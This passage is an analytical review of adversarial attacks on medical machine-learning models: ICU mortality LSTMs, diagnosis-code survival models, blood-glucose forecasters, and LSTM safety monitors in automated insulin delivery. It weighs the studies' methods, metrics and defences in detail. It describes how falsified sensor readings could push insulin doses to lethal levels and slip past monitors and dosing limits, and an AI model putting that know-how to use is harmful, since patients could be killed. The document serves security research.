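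Sun and colleagues ran the attack with several values of λ and kept the altered record with the lowest score

$$D = \sqrt{M^2 + 2P^2},$$

where M is the largest single change and P is the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight on P because they cared more about sparsity. But the numbers they report are about 0.15 for M and 0.03 for P, and at those values M² makes up 93% of the sum. The score would prefer an attack that changed 55 entries by up to 0.13 to one that changed 27 by up to 0.15. An attack chosen purely for sparsity might need considerably fewer than 27 entries.

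### How often the prediction flipped

For more than half of the patients, the attack changed the prediction from survival to death by altering about 3% of the record, or some 27 of 912 entries, with no change above 0.15 of a variable's range. The researchers applied this limit only after running the attack, when they counted how many predictions had flipped within a given maximum change.

The researchers attacked only patients whom the network had classified correctly. That is sensible for measuring an attack, but it means that "more than half of the patients" leaves out the errors the network makes without one. The published precision and recall imply that it already predicted death for about 14% of survivors. If the attack flips at least half of the other 86%, the network is wrong about at least 57% of survivors. The map of sensitive measurements also leaves out all the patients whom the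 network had already misclassified, including the one in five deaths it missed.

Turning a predicted death into a predicted survival was harder. Wang, Tang and colleagues found the same difference in *RADAR*, a study of how to detect such attacks, using a similar LSTM and data that Sun and colleagues had processed. They attribute it to the shortage of deaths in the data, which makes a model confident when it does predict one. That can't fully explain the difference in the original network, which was trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Perhaps dying patients tend to have many abnormal values at once, so correcting a few leaves the rest.

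The repetition also supports the main result. With the L1 penalty, the largest change in a successful attack averaged 0.138, and all the changes in a record added up to 0.815, equivalent to changing about six entries by 0.138 each. Without any penalty, the largest change averaged 0.427. Wang and colleagues' network may be nearly as accurate as Sun and colleagues', although its reported AUC of 0.812 makes it look much weaker. They may have computed the AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of risk scores, which would make it equal to the average of the detection rates for deaths and survivors. Their precision, recall and accuracy imply that this average was about 0.81 or 0.82. Sun and colleagues' network would score about 0.83 on the same measure.

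### The size of the changes in clinical units

Sun and colleagues do not report the minimum and maximum of any variable, but their rule for removing outliers limits each variable's range. They discarded readings more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data.) The remaining values span at most four interquartile ranges, so 0.15 of a variable's range is at most 0.6 interquartile ranges.

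Suppose the middle half of the sodium readings lay between 136 and 141 millimoles per litre. The full range would then be at most 20, and a change of 0.15 would be 3 millimoles per litre. That would turn a reading of 138 into 135 or 141, both of which doctors would consider normal.

The same fraction can matter much more for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If its quartiles were 0.7 and 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, the highest value kept would be 2.7, and 0.15 of the range would be about 0.4. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise of 0.3 within 48 hours. A change that counts as small on the normalised scale could therefore lead to a new diagnosis, and an accurate model should respond to it.

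In this example, the outlier rule would also discard every creatinine reading above 2.7, although patients with severe kidney failure have much higher values. Sun and colleagues replaced each discarded reading with the previous one, so the network may never have received some of the most alarming measurements in the database.

These conversions depend on how the researchers treated padding. They filled the missing hours of short records with a placeholder value, then normalised the data using the minimum and maximum over all patients and time steps. They don't report whether they excluded the placeholder from this calculation. If it was 0 and they included it, the sodium scale would run from 0 to about 148, and a change of 0.15 would be 22 millimoles per litre, enough to make a healthy reading life-threatening.

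### Which measurements, and at which hours

To summarise thousands of attacks, Sun and colleagues gave each entry in the table a susceptibility score. For variable i at hour j, it is

$$S_{ij} = \max_k |\Delta_{ijk}| \times \frac{\text{number of patients with } \Delta_{ijk} \neq 0}{\text{number of patients}},$$

where Δ is the change that the attack made to patient k's record. Adding the scores for all 48 hours gives a total for each variable. The table lists the five highest totals in each direction.

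| Rank | Survival to death | Score | Death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | Blood pH (tied with albumin) | 0.54 |

The top few scores in the left-hand ranking are nearly tied, with a spread of about 0.13. Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, ranks third in one direction and sixteenth of 19 in the other.

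The score multiplies how often the attack changes an entry by the largest change it makes. The prediction depends on entries that the attack often changes, but a large maximum change may mean that the prediction was hard to flip. Sun and colleagues themselves interpret large maximum changes as a sign of a confident classifier. An entry changed in 40% of patients by at most 0.05 has the same score, 0.02, as one changed in 5% of patients by up to 0.40. Because the maximum comes from a single patient, one unusual record can also raise an entry's score. The higher totals for creatinine and sodium in the right-hand column may partly reflect the larger changes needed to flip correct predictions of death.

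Attacks on individual records show what the network had learned. For one survivor, the attack produced a prediction of death by raising carbon dioxide and lowering sodium and creatinine. The change in creatinine is odd, because high creatinine is the usual warning sign. Low creatinine can indicate severe muscle loss, so the network may have learned a real pattern, but a doctor would want to know about it before trusting the model. Raising sodium some hours before the prediction made the network lean towards predicting survival, while raising it in the final hour had the opposite effect. The network apparently responded to the trend in sodium as well as its level.

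Most changes fell in the last hours of the window, as expected given that an LSTM's memory fades. The most susceptible entries were carbon dioxide, albumin and glucose at the time of prediction. Respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were instead more susceptible at earlier hours.

This pattern is only partly due to the LSTM. For the half of the patients with the shortest records, at least the first 16 hours of the table were padding. Sun and colleagues also cut the start of long records, so the window covers the last 48 hours of each record. If a record runs to the end of the stay, its final readings come just before death or discharge, when they are most informative about the outcome.

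There is also some evidence that the architecture contributes. *Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks* (2019) compares an LSTM with a transformer, a network that can use every time step directly, and reports that recent information influenced the LSTM's decisions more. The attack's penalty may matter too. In *ICU Deep Learning*, the GitHub user duanegoodner informally re-ran the experiment and found that the first successful changes were spread fairly evenly over the 48 hours, while those left after further optimisation clustered at the end. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* extends the search from single entries to patterns over time in the same database.

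### Malicious attack or measurement error

To use this attack maliciously, someone would need both the network's parameters and the ability to change about 27 specific entries in one patient's record. Wang and colleagues suggest that insurance claims could be a motive and that outside companies supplying test results could give an attacker access. But someone who can change laboratory values could also harm a patient without attacking the model, for example by entering a false potassium result that leads a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

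Sun and colleagues instead suggest that doctors could use scores from the attack to decide how often to repeat a laboratory test. They suggest that small errors in measuring creatinine, carbon dioxide or sodium could flip a prediction. Using the scores this way is more plausible, but their experiment does not test it.

The attack coordinates its changes so that they all push the prediction in the same direction, which real errors do not do. By the square-root rule for weighted sums, 27 coordinated changes have about five times the effect of 27 random ones. The attack also picks the 27 most useful entries out of 912, which increases its advantage. Sun and colleagues did not add random errors to the records, so their results do not show how often an ordinary laboratory mistake would flip a prediction.

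Filled-in values make the attack less realistic here than against a glucose forecast. A continuous glucose sensor takes a new reading every few minutes, so an attack on its data alters real measurements. In the hospital table, most laboratory entries are probably copies of the patient's average. Suppose a patient has two sodium tests in 48 hours, with results of 138 and 142, and the other 46 hours hold the average, 140. If the laboratory misreports the second result as 146, the average becomes 142. One entry rises by 4 and 46 others rise by 2, so a single mistake changes 5% of the table, all in one row. The attack can change one filled-in hour without changing the others, which no laboratory error could do. A realistic test would alter the original results and then repeat the filling-in.

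A more direct check is to add realistic amounts of noise to one measurement. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) does this for models that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to creatinine at every time step, leaves blood pressure and related variables unchanged, and measures how much the recommendation changes. Because the noise is independent at each step, it resembles a series of separate errors more than the error from a badly calibrated machine, which would shift every result the same way.

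According to the study, a sound model should barely respond because creatinine is not critical to these decisions. That assumption is open to question, since kidney function affects so much of a patient's care. The study's comparison also hides how sensitive the models are in absolute terms. Each model's robustness is calculated as 1/(1 + S), where S is its average sensitivity, and the results are then rescaled so that the best model gets 100%. Two models with sensitivities of 9 and 10 would get 100% and 91%, and so would two models with sensitivities of 0 and 0.1.

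A susceptibility map may also describe one trained network more than it describes the patient. Sun and colleagues found similar population maps when they trained on five different portions of the data, which is reassuring for the overall ranking. They didn't show that an individual patient's map, the one a nurse would use, stays the same when the network is retrained. *When Attention Fails* shows how one might check this, by training 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM from different random starting points and comparing their explanations.

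### When a low score hides a blind spot

Diastolic blood pressure had the lowest score of all 19 variables for changing survivors' predicted outcome to death. A doctor might conclude that errors in this measurement are harmless, but the network may be ignoring it even when it is dangerously abnormal.

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure in several models that predict death from 48 hours of intensive care data. The recurrent models were a standard LSTM and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each measurement separately before combining them. The others included a transformer, logistic regression and models built from decision trees. Unlike Sun and colleagues' table, the data for the recurrent models marked which values were filled in.

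The researchers took records of healthy-looking survivors and pushed one or more vital signs into a dangerous range for the whole 48 hours. The LSTM detected both high and low systolic blood pressure. It predicted a very low risk of death when diastolic pressure was abnormal, and it did not respond to low blood oxygen, very slow breathing or abnormal glucose. When only one vital sign was dangerous, the LSTM correctly predicted death in 37.8% of cases and the channel-wise LSTM in 22.4%. Logistic regression, a far simpler model, did so in 37.7%.

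The models also handled the Glasgow Coma Scale badly. The scale rates a patient's eye, verbal and movement responses, with low scores for severe impairment. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death for a patient with a movement score of 1, the worst possible. When the score improved to 3 and nothing else changed, the predicted risk rose to 58%. The models missed 66% of the injury cases.

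These percentages come from generated test cases and are not error rates for real patients. Pias and colleagues generated 177,507 cases, nearly all from five original records. They labelled most cases as deaths because the vital signs stayed in a critical range, not because anyone had died. A patient whose oxygen is dangerously low for two days while every other reading stays healthy is also very unlike the training data, though a useful monitor should still raise an alarm.

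The researchers used gradients to generate twelve of the cases. Starting from three survivors' records, they repeatedly moved the readings in the direction that increased the LSTM's error, and doctors then rated the risk of the resulting patients. The calculation is almost the same as in an adversarial attack, except that the changes were supposed to make the patient's true condition worse. These cases therefore test whether the network's prediction stays the same when it should change. A network can have this fault and also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which change its prediction when they shouldn't. Making it less sensitive to every input would make it worse at detecting real changes in a patient's condition.

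### Attacks on diagnosis and drug codes

Many hospital models take codes as input instead of measurements. Each visit has a list of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. An attacker can add, remove or replace a code, but cannot change it by a numerical amount such as 0.15.

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that combines a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each entry affects the output, with attention, the weights that some networks learn for different parts of a patient's history. The aim is to change as few entries as possible and avoid those most likely to attract notice. The attack reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08, where 1 is perfect. It was tested on attention-based models, and because attention can be added to a recurrent network or replace one,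 the result is not direct evidence about a plain LSTM. Wang and colleagues point out that the method works only for features coded as present or absent, which rules out the vital signs and laboratory values in Sun and colleagues' table.

*MedAttacker* (2021) attacks a model without seeing inside it. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose which parts of a record to change. On a set of dementia records, it beat An and colleagues' white-box attack, so that attack must have missed some changes that do more damage.

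*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacks models that predict how long a patient will go without acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 patients, with an average of 66 medical codes over five visits. The black-box attack measures how the prediction changes when each code is removed or a related one is added. It takes related codes from the official classification of diseases and drugs and keeps only those that often occur together in real records. A separate network measures the similarity between the altered and original histories, which the attack must keep at 0.90 or higher.

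The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For DeepSurv, one of the four models, the index fell from 0.693 to 0.057, which means the model ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Random changes to the codes lowered the index only to 0.564. The paper calls the first drop a reduction of about 64%, but it is a fall of about 64 percentage points, or 92% in relative terms.

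The method sorts the patients who developed kidney injury by when it happened, which makes their ranking easier to reverse. A real attacker could only guess those times. Of the 3,549 patients attacked, 2,984 had no recorded injury, so most comparable pairs probably contained one patient with a recorded injury and one without. Pushing the two groups' predictions in opposite directions reverses all of those pairs. When the test included only patients with a recorded injury, DeepSurv's index fell from 0.55 to 0.41, but two of the other models still dropped to about 0.06.

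The paper describes none of the four models as recurrent. Even so, the attack changed the last visit most often, especially its drug codes.

Heart attack was the diagnosis added most often, in 12.4% of attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research showing that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely. A model that predicts earlier kidney injury after this diagnosis is added is responding correctly to falsified data, even though the attack changed only a few codes and passed the similarity check.

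## Forecasting blood glucose for insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they must inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. An overdose can lower blood glucose enough to kill within hours. Injected insulin takes up to six hours to act fully, so a dose based only on the current reading often comes too late. Forecasts of glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead can help with timing doses.

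In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked such a forecast as part of a wider survey of approved medical devices. The system they describe has four steps:

1. A continuous glucose monitor, with a sensor under the skin, takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it to a phone app over Bluetooth.
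2. The app combines the readings with records of meals and insulin doses and sends everything to a server.
3. A model on the server forecasts the patient's glucose.
4. The system turns the forecast into a suggested insulin dose, which the app displays or the pump delivers.

Sensors report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Under the consensus limits cited in *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), readings below 70 are low and readings above 180 are high. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the app aims for 110. A forecast of 180 leads to a dose of 1.4 units. If the patient's glucose would have been 100 without the dose, the insulin lowers it to about 30, which is life-threatening.

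Elnawawy and colleagues do not calculate doses from their forecasts. The step from forecast to dose can fail even without an attack. In simulations, *From Prediction to Practice* found that both deep and linear forecasters wrongly predicted higher glucose after more background insulin, probably because pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is already high, so the two rise together in the records. *LSTMs and deep residual networks for carbohydrate and bolus recommendations* describes chained LSTMs that recommend an amount of insulin or carbohydrate without a separate dose calculation, so false readings would directly affect the recommendation.

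### The attack on the forecast

The researchers had a commercial app in mind, DreaMed Advisor Pro, but its maker keeps the forecasting method confidential. They instead used a public glucose model from *Deep Residual Time-Series Forecasting*, by Rubin-Falcone, Fox and Wiens. It is a bidirectional LSTM, in which one LSTM reads the window from oldest to newest and another reads it in reverse. The second reads the oldest values last, so an attacker may have more influence through old readings than with an ordinary LSTM.

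The data came from the 2020 part of OhioT1DM, a public data set with eight weeks of records from each of six patients. The researchers attacked seven models, one for each patient and one trained on all six. Without an attack, the average RMSE was about 18 mg/dL.

The attacker could change only the sensor readings, but could use a compromised phone to read the meals, insulin doses and finger-prick tests the patient had entered. Changing the readings still gives the attacker a lot of control, because the forecast depends mostly on past glucose. Adding meals and insulin to glucose forecasters has generally improved them very little.

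The researchers chose the false readings with URET, a toolkit that tries out changes and keeps the most damaging ones. They call the attack black-box, but URET ranks the candidates by the model's error, so someone has to run the model on them. An attacker who could only use the real app, which makes a forecast every five minutes, would need about three and a half days for 1,000 trials.

The attack succeeded if the model forecast high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal or low. The researchers set the limit for high glucose at 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and 180 after a meal. The table gives the range of success rates across patients.

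| Actual glucose | Forecast high, fasting | Forecast high, after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

### False data or adversarial examples?

The rules of the attack explain much of these high rates. URET had to choose readings between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 after a meal. Because every false reading had to be in the high range, the rules set a minimum size for each change rather than a small maximum. To falsify an after-meal reading of 100, the attacker had to add at least 80 mg/dL and could add up to 399. The paper nevertheless describes the changes in such attacks as slight.

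A program that repeated the latest reading as its forecast would fail this test every time, since the latest reading would always be above the limit. The LSTM failed less often than that for most patients. The success rates therefore mostly show that the LSTM relies on its sensor readings, as any useful forecaster must, and can't show that it is oversensitive to them.

The fasting results also need to be compared with how often the model errs without an attack. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 mg/dL, it will forecast more than 125 about 29% of the time when the true value will be 115, and 8% of the time when it will be 100. Unless the researchers excluded cases the model already got wrong, some of the fasting successes are errors it would have made anyway. This matters much less at the 180 limit.

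The attack could use readings of up to 499, yet it surprisingly failed in more than half of the after-meal cases for one patient with normal glucose. The network may discount sudden jumps, or URET may have stopped searching too early. The group's settings, given in a later paper, allow at most two successive changes and keep five candidates at a time. The researchers suggest that some patients' richer histories produce more robust models, but the difference between patients could partly reflect the search.

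An experiment could separate the two effects by running the same model on three altered versions of each window:

- changes chosen with the gradient, none larger than ordinary sensor error (say 10 mg/dL)
- random changes of the same size
- a real stretch of high glucose from another day in the same patient's record

If the first version pushed forecasts over the limit far more often than the second, the network would have a real adversarial weakness. If only the third version did so, the problem would be false data. A reference forecaster g would help to measure the difference. With f for the LSTM, x for the original readings and x′ for the altered ones, the LSTM's excess reaction is

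$$E = [f(x') - f(x)] - [g(x') - g(x)].$$

Suppose false readings raise the LSTM's forecast by 85 mg/dL and the reference's by 80. Nearly all of the LSTM's shift is then an expected response to the false readings. If changing the readings by at most 10 mg/dL raises the LSTM's forecast by 60 and the reference's by 10, most of the shift comes from the network itself.

The reference has to be a good forecaster itself. A program that extends a straight line through the last two readings would be a poor choice, because raising the newest reading by 10 and lowering the previous one by 10 would move its 30-minute forecast by 130.

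*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this experiment. It attacked the same forecaster with FGSM and PGD, limiting each change to 20 mg/dL. But it was testing detectors, so it reports how many altered readings they caught, not how far the forecasts changed. It also states that false readings stayed above 125 or 180 mg/dL. The two limits conflict for a normal reading of 90, which a change of 20 would raise only to 110.

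### Evidence from small changes

Two studies of related systems did test small changes. In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) attacked a feed-forward network for an artificial pancreas, a system that measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically. The network reads the last 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values, about three hours of data. Its units are simple enough that an optimisation program with access to the network's weights can search exactly for the best attack. The same exact search would not work on an LSTM, because its gates are smooth functions.

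When the attacker could change all 74 inputs by up to 5, the output rose by at least 20 in all 201 test cases. Changing a single input by up to 20 raised the output by at least 10 in only 2% of attempts. The attack therefore depended on combining many small changes, as adversarial examples do.

The paper seems to have swapped its glucose and insulin labels, which makes the result's meaning for glucose forecasts less clear. It gives typical glucose values as 0 to 0.3 mg/dL and typical insulin values as 100 to 300, and it measures an insulin overdose in mg/dL, a unit of concentration. The output is probably a glucose forecast. If so, the limit of 5 applied to the glucose readings, while the attacker could set the insulin values anywhere in their normal range. Part of the rise may come from false insulin records, which the Bluetooth attacker can't create.

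In *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) tested RL4BG, a controller that learned by trial and error to order insulin directly. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review by Niu and Lam (2025), summarizes the original 2024 study's results for both large and small changes to glucose readings. False readings of 400 mg/dL caused dangerously low glucose in over 40% of cases within a few hours, as one would expect from false data. Changes of only about 1 mg/dL also did disproportionate harm over time. This is much better evidence of an adversarial weakness, because no sensible dosing rule should react strongly to 1 mg/dL. However, the attacker making these small changes needed the controller's weights or an estimate of them. A controller's mistakes can also build up because each dose affects the next reading, whereas a forecast alone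 changes nothing in the body.

### Getting between the sensor and the phone

The attacker in the 2024 study intercepts the Bluetooth link between the sensor and the phone, alters the readings and passes them on. Elnawawy and colleagues base this on BLURtooth, a known weakness in how some Bluetooth devices create their encryption keys. They ran the whole experiment on stored data and did not intercept readings from a real sensor, so the study shows how altered readings might affect the forecast but doesn't measure how hard the interception would be.

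Other researchers have forged readings from a real sensor. Niu and Lam report that the Dexcom G4's wireless protocol used no cryptography and that a 2017 study showed an attacker could send false values. Newer products encrypt and authenticate their messages, though Niu and Lam warn that the protection depends on details such as how a device manages its keys. The Elnawawy group's 2025 paper cites an earlier version of Niu and Lam's review for its claim that many sensors transmit unencrypted readings, but that claim is too broad for current products.

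Each false reading also stays in the model's window for later forecasts. This weakened attacks on electricity forecasts, but it probably matters less here because the attacker always wants to raise the forecast.

Sudden changes are a bigger problem for the attacker. A jump from 100 to 180 mg/dL between two readings is a rise of 16 mg/dL per minute, and even 3 per minute is very fast. At that rate, the climb would take almost half an hour. A patient who felt well could also do a finger-prick test, which this attacker can't alter. But many patients would not check, especially at night, and Niu and Lam note that patients can't compare the phone's reading with the sensor's if the sensor has no display.

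### Training detectors on the less vulnerable patients

In 2025 the group tried to catch false readings before they reach the forecaster. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the attack to 12 patients and found again that some were much easier to attack than others. They suspected that a detector would learn more from the harder patients. To find them, they gave each moment of an attack a risk score:

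$$R_t = S \times (y_t - f(x_t))^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the forecast without the attack, $f(x_t)$ is the forecast with it and S is a severity weight.

| Forecast without attack | Forecast under attack | Weight S |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 64 |
| Normal | High | 32 |
| Low | Normal | 16 |
| High | Low | 8 |
| High | Normal | 4 |
| Normal | Low | 2 |

Raising a forecast from 90 to 210 scores 32 × 120², or 460,800. In the worst cases, a patient who needs sugar might receive insulin. The researchers say that specialists should set the weights, but they had no access to specialists, so they doubled the weight at each step. The table has no row for a forecast that is high both before and after the attack, so an attack that moves a forecast from 190 to 400 has no weight, even though it could cause a large overdose.

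These arbitrary weights probably had little effect on which patients the method chose. *ROAST* replaced them with a single weight taken from a regression, 10.78 for glucose, and the method still picked the same three patients as less vulnerable. A constant multiplies every patient's score equally, so it can't change how the patients group together. But the new score measures how far the attack moved the reading instead of the forecast, so a patient whose forecast becomes dangerous after a tiny change in the reading would look safe.

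The researchers then trained three detectors on data from those three patients and compared them with detectors trained on data from all 12. The nearest-neighbour detector classifies each reading using the seven most similar examples in its training data. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around its training data and flags whatever falls outside. The third, MAD-GAN, uses LSTMs to learn how several measurements normally change together.

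| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class SVM | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | none (already 1) | about the same |

The researchers' explanation is plausible. One of the vulnerable patients often has high glucose without any attack, so a false high reading looks ordinary. The less vulnerable patients tend to have more readings in the normal range, so a detector trained on them is more likely to flag a high reading.

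But genuine high readings then look suspicious too, and patients need insulin for those. Every false reading in the URET attack is at least 125 mg/dL, so a rule that flagged all readings of 125 mg/dL or higher would have perfect recall, but it would be useless to most people with diabetes because it would also flag many of their genuine readings. Recall against this attack is therefore informative only if false alarms are rare.

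False alarms don't seem to be rare. Against FGSM in *ROAST*, the one-class SVM had a precision of about 0.54. If the test contained equal numbers of genuine and altered readings, the SVM flagged genuine ones about 85% as often as altered ones. Selective training cut the nearest-neighbour detector's precision from 0.60 to 0.39. One cause may be that the researchers kept a setting that treats about half of the training data as anomalies, although the comparison detectors in *ROAST* learned only from genuine readings. For a sensor that takes 288 readings a day, that would mean around 140 false alarms a day.

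MAD-GAN's results look far better, with perfect recall in the 2025 study and a precision of 0.9996 against FGSM, but the way it was tested may explain this. MAD-GAN examines windows of 12 readings. If half the readings were altered at random, and one altered reading made a whole window count as an attack, nearly every window would be an attack. A detector that flagged everything would then score about as well. Testing MAD-GAN on long stretches of genuine data would show whether it also flags nearly everything.

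None of these attackers tried to evade detection, and Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that one who did could lower the detector's recall. Even without such an attacker, selective training did slightly worse against PGD than training on all patients, with an average recall of 0.62 instead of 0.65 across three medical data sets.

### Limiting what a model can order

Another defence limits the damage when the model is wrong. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built *GlucOS*, an insulin delivery system that lets people use any forecasting model, even a malicious one. It runs that model alongside a simple controller that responds only to current glucose and to insulin already in the body.

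The design rests on the idea that all correct dosing methods deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing. A good forecaster can deliver insulin early, before a meal raises glucose. GlucOS therefore lets the model run ahead of the simple controller by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs between meals:

1. Every five minutes, both the model and the simple controller propose a delivery rate.
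2. The system adds up how far the model has departed from the simple controller over the past three hours.
3. If the total is within the limit, the pump follows the model.
4. If not, the system reduces the model's order to fit the limit.

For someone who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, the model can deliver three extra units before an expected meal. If the meal doesn't come, the glucose the body keeps producing gradually uses up the extra insulin.

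Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 simulated patients with a model that output ten times the right dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL the whole time. With it, their glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for 78.22% of the time, above the recommended 70%. When the model worked normally, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 93.49% to 92.88% for adults and from 85.23% to 82.38% for adolescents, the worst-affected group. One person has used the full system for daily treatment since November 2023. In one reported week, that person's glucose was in range 97.2% of the time and never below 70 mg/dL.

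However, the researchers explicitly exclude tampered glucose sensors from the attacks they consider. This matters because the simple controller reads the same sensor as the model. Suppose a patient's glucose is 100 and the attacker makes the sensor report 220. Both the model and the simple controller then order more insulin, so the difference between them may be too small to trigger the limit.

The system's other checks have the same weakness. One stops insulin delivery if glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected from recent insulin doses. An attacker who keeps the readings high makes glucose appear to fall less than expected. Another warns of low glucose by extending the trend of the last 20 minutes of readings, which the attacker has also replaced.

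GlucOS would be more useful against a true adversarial example. If changes of a few mg/dL made a network order a large dose, the simple controller would barely react, and the limit would block most of the excess. However, the 2024 attack did not isolate this sensitivity to small changes, and it mainly exploited another weakness that GlucOS leaves open.

Detecting falsified sensor readings requires other evidence, such as a second sensor, a finger-prick test or a model of how the patient's body responds. *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor* (Emre Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks that add a bias to the readings of an artificial pancreas. Meals make these attacks harder to detect because an unannounced meal also causes a rise in glucose that can't be explained by the insulin record. The same difficulty applies to monitors that check insulin commands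 if they rely on the compromised sensor.

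## Safety monitors for automated insulin delivery

In an automated insulin system, a recurrent network can also act as a safety monitor. An ordinary controller reads the glucose sensor and orders insulin, and the network checks each order before the pump carries it out. An attack on a glucose forecast can cause a wrong dose, while an attack on the monitor can let one through. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) attacked such a monitor in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*.

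The experiments used two simulated systems. One combines OpenAPS, open-source control software that some people with diabetes use, with a patient simulator called Glucosym. The other combines a simpler controller with the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical testing. Each system produced 8,800 simulations of about 12 hours, or 1.32 million five-minute steps.

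In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) simulate a patient who sleeps through the night without eating. At some point the software disrupts the controller, for example by freezing its glucose reading or setting the insulin rate to the maximum. The researchers label a period hazardous if an index of the risk from high or low glucose passes a threshold and keeps rising. The disruptions led to hazards in 33.9% of the Glucosym simulations and 39.3% of the UVA-Padova simulations.

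The LSTM monitor has two layers, of 128 and 64 units. It reads the last 30 minutes of data (six steps) and estimates the probability that the insulin orders will lead to a hazard. For comparison, the researchers trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network with no memory. On unaltered data, the LSTM had an F1 score of 0.93 in the Glucosym system and 0.95 in the UVA-Padova system, while the MLP scored 0.89 and 0.71.

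The monitor's correct answer is clearer here than for an engine or a hospital patient, because it depends on what later happened to the simulated patient's glucose. Altering only the monitor's copy of the data can't change that outcome. In a real device, though, false sensor readings would usually reach the controller too and change the dose.

### Random noise and FGSM

In one example, the controller had ordered the pump to keep delivering insulin at the same rate. FGSM changed the monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93.39% confidence to "safe" with 99.98% confidence.

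The researchers compared FGSM with Gaussian noise over the whole data set. They used ε values between 0.01 and 0.2 for FGSM, and noise with a standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 times that of the data. They measured robustness error, the share of predictions that change when the input changes. In both systems, both networks had larger robustness errors under FGSM than under noise.

The paper doesn't state how the inputs were scaled. If ε is also in standard deviations, FGSM did more damage with smaller changes, since noise at the 0.5 level moves a reading by 0.4 standard deviations on average. But the noise affected only the sensor data, while FGSM also altered the insulin orders, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would move the same inputs up or down at random by exactly ε.

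Robustness error also doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. A monitor that always predicted "safe" would have a robustness error of zero, and a wrong prediction that noise corrected would count as a failure. F1 is more useful, but it can mislead too. In the UVA-Padova system, the MLP's F1 rose with the noise because the MLP had been missing many hazards and the noise set off extra alarms, some of which were correct.

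In the Glucosym system, noise cut the LSTM's F1 by 36.8% and the MLP's by 9.1%. If these drops are relative to the clean scores, the LSTM ended at about 0.59 and the MLP at about 0.81, which reverses their ranking. The LSTM held up better in the UVA-Padova system. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences in the sensor data and to the larger share of faulty samples.

Another possible explanation is the training data. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, point out that the UVA-Padova simulator includes a model of sensor noise, so an LSTM trained on its data has already learned to cope with some noise. *Short note on the behavior of recurrent neural network* (2019) reports that LSTMs trained on a noiseless series became extremely sensitive to small changes, while those trained on noisy data relied less on each input. Training on noisy data would not protect a monitor from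 adversarially chosen changes, and nearly all the monitors had larger robustness errors under FGSM in the UVA-Padova system than in the Glucosym one.

The stronger noise levels are also unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues wanted changes that existing error detectors would miss. If the glucose readings have a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, noise at half that level would typically change the difference between consecutive readings by 28 mg/dL. One of the simple monitors in the 2021 study responds to much smaller changes, raising an alarm if glucose rises by more than 3 mg/dL or falls by more than 5 mg/dL between readings.

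### Do changes accumulate in the LSTM's memory?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that FGSM affects the MLP less because the MLP has no memory in which changes can accumulate. This is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of how much data each network reads. In the 2021 study, an MLP with the same layer sizes read only the current step. If the 2022 version did too, the LSTM, which read six steps, gave an attacker six times as many values to alter. A network without memory would give an attacker just as many if it read all six steps.

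Accumulation of errors also explains the damage from random noise less well, because independent errors partly cancel. The LSTM reads six steps, so it can learn to use the trend in the readings. Noise may have hurt it in the Glucosym system by hiding that trend.

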